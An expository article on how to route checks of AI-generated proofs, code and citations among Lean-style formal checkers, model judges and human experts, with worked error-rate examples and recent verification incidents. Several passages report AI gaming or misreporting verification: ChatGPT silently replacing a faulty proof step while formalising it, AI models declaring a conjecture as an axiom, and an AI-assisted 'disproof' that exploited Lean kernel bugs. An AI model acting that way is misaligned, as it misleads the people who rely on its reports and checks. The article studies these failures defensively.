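# Routing verification questions between formal checkers, model judges and human experts

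## Three kinds of verifier and how their errors are measured

Verifying AI output means deciding whether its statements are correct. Large language models now write proofs, computer programs, legal memoranda and research papers, often faster than anyone can check them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in a single repository, and only about 42% of the main results came with a machine-checkable version, according to Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) argue in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* that the work of re-checking results currently limits AI-assisted research more than the ability to generate them. Three kinds of verifier can share this work: programs that check formal proofs or specifications by fixed rules, AI models that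 act as judges, and human experts. Routing means choosing a verifier for each question.

An AI-written research report about scheduling jobs on a set of machines might contain a theorem that a certain algorithm never takes more than twice the shortest possible time, a program that implements the algorithm, a citation crediting a lemma to an older paper, and a sentence in the introduction presenting the result as an important advance. Each is a claim, a statement that can be right or wrong by itself, and each raises the verification question of whether it is correct.

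A proof checker can settle a theorem once somebody has written it in the checker's language. Related tools can check a program against a specification. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a verification engine rejects a proposed invariant (a condition meant to stay true while the program runs) if it does not hold. People still have to review the specification, because a program can satisfy a specification that omits what its users wanted.

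Neither tool helps with the citation. A database lookup can show that the older paper exists, but a person or a model has to read it to find out whether it contains the lemma. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians who refereed AI-written proofs found citations to papers that do not contain the claimed results.

The remaining question is whether a result is important. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) splits a journal referee's job into correctness, fidelity (does the paper prove what it claims to prove?), significance, understanding and credit. On this account, a proof checker takes over only correctness and part of fidelity. The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) follows the same division. The proof assistant Lean checked every solution, but the organisers had already picked the 68 open problems for their mathematical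 interest and difficulty.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks verification signals, with formal verifiers at the top, executable tests and physical measurements below them, and human judgement and model opinion near the bottom. This is a sensible ranking of how firm a verdict is, but it gives little help with the importance claim, for which none of the higher-ranked signals are available.

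An expert could check all four claims, but there are too few experts, so large evaluations already divide the work on a single submission. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a competition in which AI models summarised the proofs and the code, a Lean expert evaluated the Lean files, and separate human reviewers examined different parts of the entries before giving the final verdicts.

### What goes in, what comes out and what it costs

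A formal checker takes a formal statement, which is the claim rewritten in the checker's language, together with a proof of it. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel applies fixed logical rules to accept or reject the proof. Acceptance establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it matches the original claim. Rejection means that this particular proof failed, and the claim may still be true. The check is fast. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as more than seventeen million lines of Lean written with the AI model Claude. Fukui recounts that several independently written checkers had accepted it within a day.

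Most of the expense comes earlier, in translation. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, used AI agents to translate economics and computation papers into Lean, and estimated the cost at about $16,000 in token prices for 13 finished papers and roughly five in progress. That figure excludes the human work of checking that the Lean statements match the papers, most of which was still to be done. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, used 30,000 agents to translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages within a week. *Beyond the Library* (2026) puts the cost of that run at $100,000, and Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that a team of human experts would have cost at least as much.

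A model judge takes the output in ordinary language, along with instructions and sometimes a reference answer or search tools. It returns a label such as "correct" or "incorrect", often with a confidence level and a written explanation. Since nobody has to translate anything first, a model judge can assess all four claims in the scheduling report, and a verdict takes seconds. In *HALLMARK*'s tests of citation checkers (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), most models needed 1 to 10 seconds per citation, and one that reasons at length needed about 19.

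A model judge's verdict is not guaranteed to be correct, and judges differ in which kind of error they make as well as how often they err. Among the older models that *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The test sets differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the two judges, but they are clearly not interchangeable.

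A human expert reads the whole document and judges it using knowledge of the field. Abouzaid and colleagues recruited 30 mathematicians to grade 39 AI solutions to research-level problems, with two or three referees per solution and a two-day meeting in June 2026. The referees used a four-level scale, from essentially flawless through minor and major revisions to rejection. They gave correctness the most weight and also assessed novelty, exposition and the use of citations. One expert report can therefore cover the theorem, the citation and, at least partly, the importance of the result, but it takes days of work by busy people who are hard to find.

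### Two error rates and a base rate

A verifier can err in two ways. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong claims that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct claims that it rejects. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are more common in the literature, but they can refer to opposite errors in different papers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the fraction of incorrect answers that a verifier accepts, while Kim and colleagues define it as the fraction of valid citations that a checker wrongly flags.

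The two rates describe the verifier, but how far a user can trust a particular verdict also depends on the base rate, which is the share of claims reaching the verifier that are correct.

Suppose 1,000 claims arrive and 10% of them are wrong, so the base rate of right claims is 90%. The verifier catches 90% of the wrong claims and rejects 5% of the right ones. It therefore rejects 90 of the 100 wrong claims and accepts 10, and it accepts 855 of the 900 right claims and rejects 45. An accepted claim is very likely to be right, since only 10 of the 865 are wrong. A rejection is less reliable, because 45 of the 135 rejected claims are right. If half of the 1,000 claims were wrong, the same verifier would accept 525, of which 50 would be wrong, and reject 475, of which 25 would be right.

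| | 10% of claims wrong | 50% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims accepted | 10 | 50 |
| Right claims accepted | 855 | 475 |
| Share of acceptances that are wrong | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Wrong claims rejected | 90 | 450 |
| Right claims rejected | 45 | 25 |
| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 33.3% | 5.3% |

Nothing about the verifier has changed, yet its acceptances are now about eight times as likely to be wrong, and its rejections have become fairly reliable. In general, with base rate *b*, false acceptance rate *a* and false rejection rate *r*:

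- share of acceptances that are wrong = (1 − *b*)*a* / ((1 − *b*)*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))
- share of rejections that are mistaken = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*))

The two columns could also describe two verifiers working in sequence. If half the claims the first verifier receives are wrong, it passes on 525 claims, of which 9.5% are wrong. A second verifier with the same error rates then receives nearly the same mix of claims as in the left-hand column. About a third of its rejections will be mistaken, compared with one in nineteen of the first verifier's. (This assumes that the two verifiers' errors are unrelated, which is often false.) Trusting every rejection equally would discard many good claims at the second stage.

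Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The verifier gives the right verdict on 94.5% of the claims in the first case and 92.5% in the second, a difference few people would notice. When correct claims are rare, a verifier could score well by rejecting everything, as Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*.

Base rates in practice vary at least as much as in the table. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results of an expert-refereed test from October 2026, in which five AI systems attempted the same ten research problems. The best system got nine right and the weakest got none. If a verifier had checked only the weakest system's answers, every acceptance would have been an error.

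At the other extreme, most citations in published papers are valid. Kim and colleagues treat 2% as a realistic rate of fabricated citations for a conference. At that rate, valid entries far outnumber fabricated ones, so even the best independent checker in their comparison, which wrongly flags just 5% of valid entries, produces mostly false alarms. Only about 16% of its flags point to a real fabrication, and the rest are false accusations against authors.

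*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how an AI verifier performed when correct answers were scarce. In December 2025, the researchers ran an AI agent on 700 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent's built-in verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of these, and they found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed.

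The verifier's false acceptance rate was at least a fifth, since at most 637 of the 700 problems can have received a wrong answer. Its false rejection rate is unknown, because humans graded only the answers it had accepted. Only 13 of the 63 technically correct answers addressed the problem as Erdős had meant it, so even a perfect check of the mathematics would have left mostly answers that did not address the intended problem.

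### Declining to answer, and passing a claim on

A verifier can escalate a question, which means passing it to another verifier, usually a more expensive one, instead of giving a verdict. Many verifiers attach a confidence to each verdict and escalate when that confidence is below a set level, called the escalation threshold. A verifier's coverage is the share of questions it answers without escalating, and its selective risk is its error rate on those questions.

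Kim and colleagues' rule-based citation checker catches 99.2% of the bad citations among the 86% of entries it decides. If its undecided entries are counted as valid, the figure drops to 82.0%. Both figures are accurate, but they should be reported together because a reader who saw only the higher one would not know that it excludes the hard cases.

When several verifiers act in turn, each one is a tier, and there are two ways to connect them. In one, a single tier settles each claim. Kim and colleagues start with a rule-based checker that marks each citation as verified, fabricated or uncertain, and only the uncertain ones go on to a language model with search tools. The checker's other verdicts are final, so a fabricated citation that it marks as verified never reaches the model. If citations that neither tier can resolve count as fabricated, the best version catches 99.0% of the bad citations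 and wrongly flags 3.7% of the good ones. These results are probably an upper bound on performance, since the team developed the checker alongside the benchmark.

The other arrangement requires every tier to accept the result. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) first applies a deterministic test that takes little compute, then has a model judge examine only what passes. One such test checks whether an agent's answer occurs anywhere in the text it retrieved. In a small pilot of 47 runs with a weak model, these tests produced eight of the nine corrections without an extra model call. The judge is still needed because the tests miss any error their rules don't cover. Medvedev and colleagues apply the same principle with different verifiers. A person reviews the starting assumptions of a scientific argument and Lean checks what follows from them, so the conclusion must pass both checks.

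The choice between these arrangements determines which mistakes a later tier can correct. When every tier must accept a claim, later tiers may catch some of the 10 wrong claims that the first tier accepted in the example, but they cannot recover the 45 correct claims it rejected, and each further tier can reject more. This is why Nie and colleagues, whose model verifier discards candidates before human experts see the rest, first cap its false rejection rate and only then try to remove as many invalid candidates as possible. When one tier settles each claim, no later tier reviews either kind of mistake, so the results depend heavily on whether the first tier escalates the right questions.

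Anyone who has to check large amounts of AI output must work out which verifier suits which claim, when a verifier should escalate instead of answering, and how the errors of several verifiers combine.

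## What a formal checker's verdict establishes

The best known formal checker is Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program for writing and checking proofs in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, and mathematicians now use it more than any other proof assistant, as Hales notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Its users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

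A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026), in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, start with the fact that the geometric mean of two numbers is never more than their ordinary average. With the names changed, it looks like this:

```
theorem mean_bound (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
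  sorry
```

The brackets introduce two real numbers and the hypotheses that neither is negative. The conclusion follows the colon, and the proof goes after `:=`. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning.

To replace the `sorry`, a person or an AI model usually writes short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an expression or split a problem into cases. Lean expands these into a chain of logical steps, and the kernel checks every step against its rules. The software that expands the tactics doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel should reject a bad step. For the same reason, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how long it is. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced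 a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

A pass from a formal checker covers only the formal statement, which may not be the claim the reader has in mind. In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* on his Xena blog. The post lists four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it: whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

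### Whether the statement matches

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's example of a bad translation amounts to this:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* and *zⁿ* differ. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed.

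This version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because it allows all three numbers to be zero. Anyone trying to prove it would at least get stuck, and sooner or later would notice the missing condition. A "disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem" using the same formal statement would be worse, because it would need only the three zeros and the kernel would correctly accept it. Translations that make a theorem easier are dangerous too. If the translator had limited *n* to multiples of four, the code would cover only a case that Fermat proved himself, and a proof of it would pass every mechanical check.

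Someone who reads Lean can spot the zero in a few seconds. Other statements are much harder to read because they rest on definitions that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof.

Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of it. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to no general family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and he considered the existence of the proof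 by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

The proof is evidence that the definitions are correct, but it only guards against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. If the definitions allowed too many groups onto the list, or defined "simple group" too narrowly, the theorem would be weaker than intended but still provable.

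The results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 show how often Lean code can fail to match a paper's main theorem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the results, which came from an internal model. Buzzard counts 722 papers, while Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts, probably because three papers have since been retracted. Of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

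OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and the 38 theorems may all be true. But a user who assumed that the presence of Lean code meant the headline result had been checked would be wrong at least about one time in eight, since this count leaves out subtler mismatches. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers had still not been checked against all four of his questions, though he had no reason to expect failures.

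The three retracted papers had no Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning in OpenAI's notes that some of the unformalized results could have issues, and the retractions fit that warning. They are limited evidence, though, because the same sign error led to all three.

Checking that a Lean statement matches the one in the paper is less work than checking the proof. Garg puts the definitions and theorem statements that appear in a paper into one compact file, separate from the proofs, which can run past a hundred thousand lines. A person has to review only that file, because Lean checks everything that connects it to the proofs. A model judge also compares each statement in the paper with its Lean version. LeanTrail, the system in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), requires its model judge to find a condition in the paper for every hypothesis in the Lean statement,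 and a Lean counterpart for every hypothesis and every part of the conclusion in the paper. The judge has a separate label, needed for papers like the one on Lech's conjecture, for Lean results that help with a proof but aren't the result itself. Liehr and colleagues trained their own community with a game in which a language model wrote two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and players had to find the error.

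All of these methods rely on a model or a person to answer the question, so they are subject to that model's or person's error rate. More formal checking can't help here. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small AI-written website asked Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted every file. AI agents then compared the pages with the files and found thirteen statements, since corrected, that overstated what the files proved. One site's audit of itself can't give a general rate, but the proofs accompanying all thirteen overstatements were correct.

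### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

Checking that a formal proof compiles can require a powerful machine and security precautions. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling Lean code can execute arbitrary commands, including ones that delete files.

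Whether a proof compiles also depends on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files had stopped compiling under newer releases, although their theorems were still true. These were false rejections, and the proofs could be repaired without changing the theorems.

Lean code can compile without proving the theorem. An earlier result that the proof uses may contain a `sorry`, or the author may have declared an extra axiom. An AI model could even declare the conjecture itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference explains how to read the list. Three axioms are standard: statements that imply each other are equal, an element can be chosen from every non-empty collection, and equivalent objects become equal when grouped together. An entry called `sorryAx`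 means that the proof is incomplete somewhere. Any other entry means that the proof establishes the theorem only if that axiom holds.

Lean's standard axioms assume little more than most mathematicians already accept. Its logic is consistent if and only if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent with the added assumption that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove the stronger result that Lean and this extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements in second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

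The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources, which include unreviewed AI output. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the untrusted author submits a solution file. Comparator then confirms that the statement and all the definitions it depends on are identical in the two files, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that every kernel in use accepts it. This prevents a solution from quietly changing the meaning of a symbol, but it can't catch a mistake in the challenge file, so somebody still has to read the statement.

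### When the kernel is wrong

Buzzard's question about kernel bugs would have seemed far-fetched a year earlier. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. The disproof was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel that made it possible to prove any statement.

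According to De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported the bug on 28 July. The Lean team proposed a fix within an hour and released a new version the same day. According to the Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), comparator alone did not protect against the bug, and anyone who handles untrusted proofs should also update nanoda. This was the second such bug in a week. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, but that one did not affect comparator (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026).

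Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on the rival proof assistant Isabelle for decades, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error of this kind after it got past a proof assistant's kernel. Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them, which takes considerable memory, and the one time a second check was needed, the second program failed as well. Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel. Isabelle builds features such as recursive data types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. He concedes that Isabelle has had bugs of its own.

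De Moura published his account two days later. He doesn't mention Paulson, but the account bears directly on the doubt. The disproof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Afterwards Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search the official kernel with an AI system specialised in security, and they found several more programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them.

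Those are close to the cases that Paulson had never seen, but they came from a deliberate search and nobody had yet used them in a purported proof. They suggest that a second kernel protects well against ordinary faults. It protects less well against an author who knows of a bug in each kernel, and how much it helps then depends on how independently the kernels' developers worked. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept and then by how many valid ones they reject, an order that reflects what users fear most.

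In October 2026, Lean began shipping with a kernel that has its own proof of correctness. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that the AI model Claude wrote this kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. "Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from ordinary sets, so it can never accept a proof of a falsehood. A programming mistake in the kernel could no longer cause a false acceptance. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

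The proof still assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, so con-leche isn't fully independent of that kernel. A fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also introduce errors, so Lean includes con-ron, a Rust translation that uses a different compiler. A single command now runs a project through all the kernels that Lean ships. De Moura warns that this won't work for the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. Some people are proposing libraries of more than a billion.

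Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people used con-leche in November, when they rushed to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without instructions to do so. Statements that don't match the paper are a far more common problem. OpenAI's release contained 38 of them, and no kernel can detect such mismatches.

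### A true theorem and a sound argument

If all four of Buzzard's questions have good answers, the theorem is true, but the written proof in the paper could still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean may give no assurance about the written proof.

When an AI model translates a written proof into Lean, it receives a formal statement and the written proof, drafts Lean code, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. No step compares the Lean proof with the written one. If the written proof contains a mistake, the model can get Lean to accept its code only by departing from the written proof.

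In one small test, ChatGPT was given a faulty proof that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and both of its factors are non-negative in the range. When asked to write the faulty argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change and returned code that compiled. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the faulty proof was correct.

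A Lean proof can differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two versions. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs *m* + 5, and so requires a smoother input. The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up the terms of a series. Elsewhere the paper and the Lean code use different methods to get different bounds on the same pressure term, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

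None of this shows that the paper is wrong, as Bastounis and colleagues say themselves. They also accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Most of the disagreement goes away once one separates the claim that the theorem is true from the claim that the written argument is sound. The first needs a faithful formal statement and a checked proof, which can be any valid proof, while the second needs somebody to check the argument as written.

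The claim that a correct formal proof gives no information about the written one is slightly too strong. A written proof of a false theorem must contain an error, and a formal proof rules out that kind of failure by showing that the theorem is true. It leaves open whether each step of the written proof is valid, as the polynomial example shows.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving a text's ambiguities, which a program must do to translate it faithfully, is harder in general than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, but people routinely establish that particular programs stop. Similarly, the theorem rules out an automatic translator that is faithful on every possible text, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking the translation of a particular paper.

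How much the gap matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only needs to know that smooth flows can break down can rely on the Lean proof. Someone who wants to use the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives in another paper is relying on a claim that the Lean code doesn't cover. Journals and students who hope to learn the method also rely on more than the Lean code covers, and the expert committees that now examine AI proofs have to read the argument themselves.

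Some systems that translate written proofs into Lean deliberately let the Lean proof differ from the original. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) advises its model to ignore the written proof on certain number theory problems and try every case in the range instead, because Lean handles that more easily. This is sensible if the aim is to prove the theorem.

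To check the written argument itself, a system has to follow it closely. *FaithSieve* (2026) breaks a proof into small steps and uses Lean to check individual ones. The steps have to be small because a strong automatic prover may prove a large step in its own way and miss a local error in the original. Each step then needs its own formal statement, so whether the formal statement matches the written one has to be checked once per step instead of once per theorem. Translating the finished Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the problem, since someone would have to check that translation and compare it with the original.

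### Programs, specifications and tests

Software raises the same issue, because a proof that a program is correct shows only that the program meets its specification, the formal description of what it should do.

The scheduling program from the AI-written report should produce schedules that never take more than twice the shortest possible time. If the specification says only that every job runs exactly once and that no machine runs two jobs at the same time, a program that runs all the jobs one after another on a single machine meets it. With ten machines and ten equal jobs, that schedule takes ten times the shortest possible time. Lean would still accept a valid proof that the program meets the specification. To exclude this program, someone has to notice that the specification lacks a limit on total time and add one.

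A real case involved lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents built it and proved it correct on their own, as *who watches the watchers* recounts. The specification, which Lean (2026) presented in a June talk, is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. This is a good specification, and nobody found a bug in the code it covers. A later search did find two bugs outside it. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, and no specification ruled that out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs in order to run. The proofs had taken for granted that the runtime works. (The runtime is separate from the kernel, so this bug cast no doubt on the proofs themselves.)

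Both failures resemble ones from mathematics. The missing specification is like a Lean file that proves a corollary instead of the main theorem, and the runtime error is like a fault in the machinery that every proof relies on. There seems to be no count for AI-written program specifications like the 38 in 290 for OpenAI's theorems. The risk may be higher for software, because a mathematician can compare a Lean statement with a theorem in a paper, but the users of a program have often never written down what they want from it.

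Most software has no proof, only a test suite, which is a set of inputs with a check on each result. A pass establishes that the program behaved as expected on those inputs. If the scheduling program stays within twice the shortest time on thirty test cases, it could still exceed that limit on the thirty-first, and a program that had stored thirty good schedules would also pass. A proof of the time limit would cover every possible input. But tests run the finished program on a real machine, including its compiler and runtime, so they can expose faults that a proof assumes are absent, such as the memory error in lean-zip. Like proofs, tests depend on somebody deciding what counts as correct, and a wrong program will pass if it matches a wrong expectation.

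## What a model judge's verdict establishes

Most claims in AI output have no formal proof or test suite. The only reason to trust a model judge's verdict on them is the judge's track record on similar claims. Those records vary widely, and much of the variation comes from what the judge receives along with the claim.

### Setting up a judge

For short answers, the prompt usually contains a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and the judge replies "correct" or "incorrect". *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) explains that the judge should measure the candidate against the reference it receives. A mistake in the reference therefore becomes a mistake in the verdict. The paper also investigates how a judge's own knowledge can keep it from following the reference.

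For a proof, the reference is a complete solution, though a valid proof may take a different route. The judge may also receive a marking scheme that lists the points for each part. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls judging with both documents "full" and judging with neither "blind". A blind judge has to work out what a correct solution would contain.

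When no reference answer is available, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps when the model's answer is right but hurts when it is wrong, because the judge then marks down correct answers that differ from its own. Even a good reference may not help much if the prompt merely includes it, so *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also gives the judge instructions for using it, such as choosing whichever of two outputs resembles it more closely. That works for comparing quality or style, but it is unreliable for checking proofs because a wrong proof can closely resemble a right one.

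The final verdict can come from a single run or from a vote, either across repeated runs of one model or across several different models. The vote may require a majority or unanimity.

### Agreement, chance and correctness

Researchers usually evaluate a model judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. This measures agreement, which is the same as correctness only if the experts are right. A proof with a false step is wrong even if the experts and the judge all accept it. An exam answer in law, by contrast, may have no single correct grade.

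Agreement, like accuracy, can also look high for a judge that simply rejects everything. If an expert passes 30 of 100 proofs, such a judge agrees with the expert 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their overall pass rates but gave verdicts independently. For the judge that fails everything, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.70, so kappa is 0.

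Suppose a judge also passes 30 proofs, 20 of which the expert passed. The two agree on 20 passes and 60 fails, or 80% of the proofs. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, so the judge is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa doesn't measure how often the judge makes each kind of error. This judge accepts 10 of the 70 proofs the expert failed (14%) and rejects 10 of the 30 the expert passed (33%).

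For grades on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 7, a seven-point disagreement counts 49 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Human experts don't agree perfectly with each other either. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), the kappa between pairs of human graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83 on graduate-level proofs in graph theory. A judge's kappa means little without the kappa between human graders on the same material.

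### Grading Olympiad proofs

Ospanov and colleagues built a test from the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They planted errors in correct solutions, with each error designed to lose particular points under the marking scheme. This produced 48 solutions with human-verified grades from 0 to 7. Two expert annotators reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76, and their grades were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions.

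The study covers 20 models, 14 of which appear in the results for these 48 solutions. None matched the experts. When given the reference solution and marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, a minimum for automated scoring that the researchers borrowed from educational testing. In the blind setting, the best model reached 0.53.

The models also differed widely. With a standard prompt and a majority vote over 16 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.64, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.45, Qwen3.5-27B 0.30 and Kimi K2.5 0.28. Kimi gave about two points too many on average. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without the reference and marking scheme, because they often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

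Voting over 16 runs improved on a single run by only about 5% in the full setting, because the models were set to give nearly the same response each time. Results improved more with a method in which a model argues for each possible grade and then judges the arguments, with extra runs for close cases. This method raised Gemini from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen from 0.30 to 0.57, but DeepSeek only from 0.64 to 0.66. It also needs a reference solution, so a blind judge can't use it.

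Grayzel (2026) had reached a more encouraging result two months earlier in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*. The judges received an Olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate solution, and were assessed mainly on how often they agreed with human graders on pass or fail, with a pass mark of 6 out of 7. On 200 solutions, agreement was 87.5% (κ = 0.72) for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, 86.0% (κ = 0.66) for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 85.5% (κ = 0.68) for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% (κ ≈ 0.65) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grading all 200 cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude.

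The sample is too small to rank these four models, but it shows that the cheap judges were not much worse than the expensive ones. The cheap judges may still be wrong in most cases where the two kinds disagree. When *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-5.4, the two disagreed on 17 proofs, and a manual check found GPT-5.4 right on 13. The researchers kept the cheaper judge anyway, because using GPT-5.4 for the full benchmark would have cost about $4,800.

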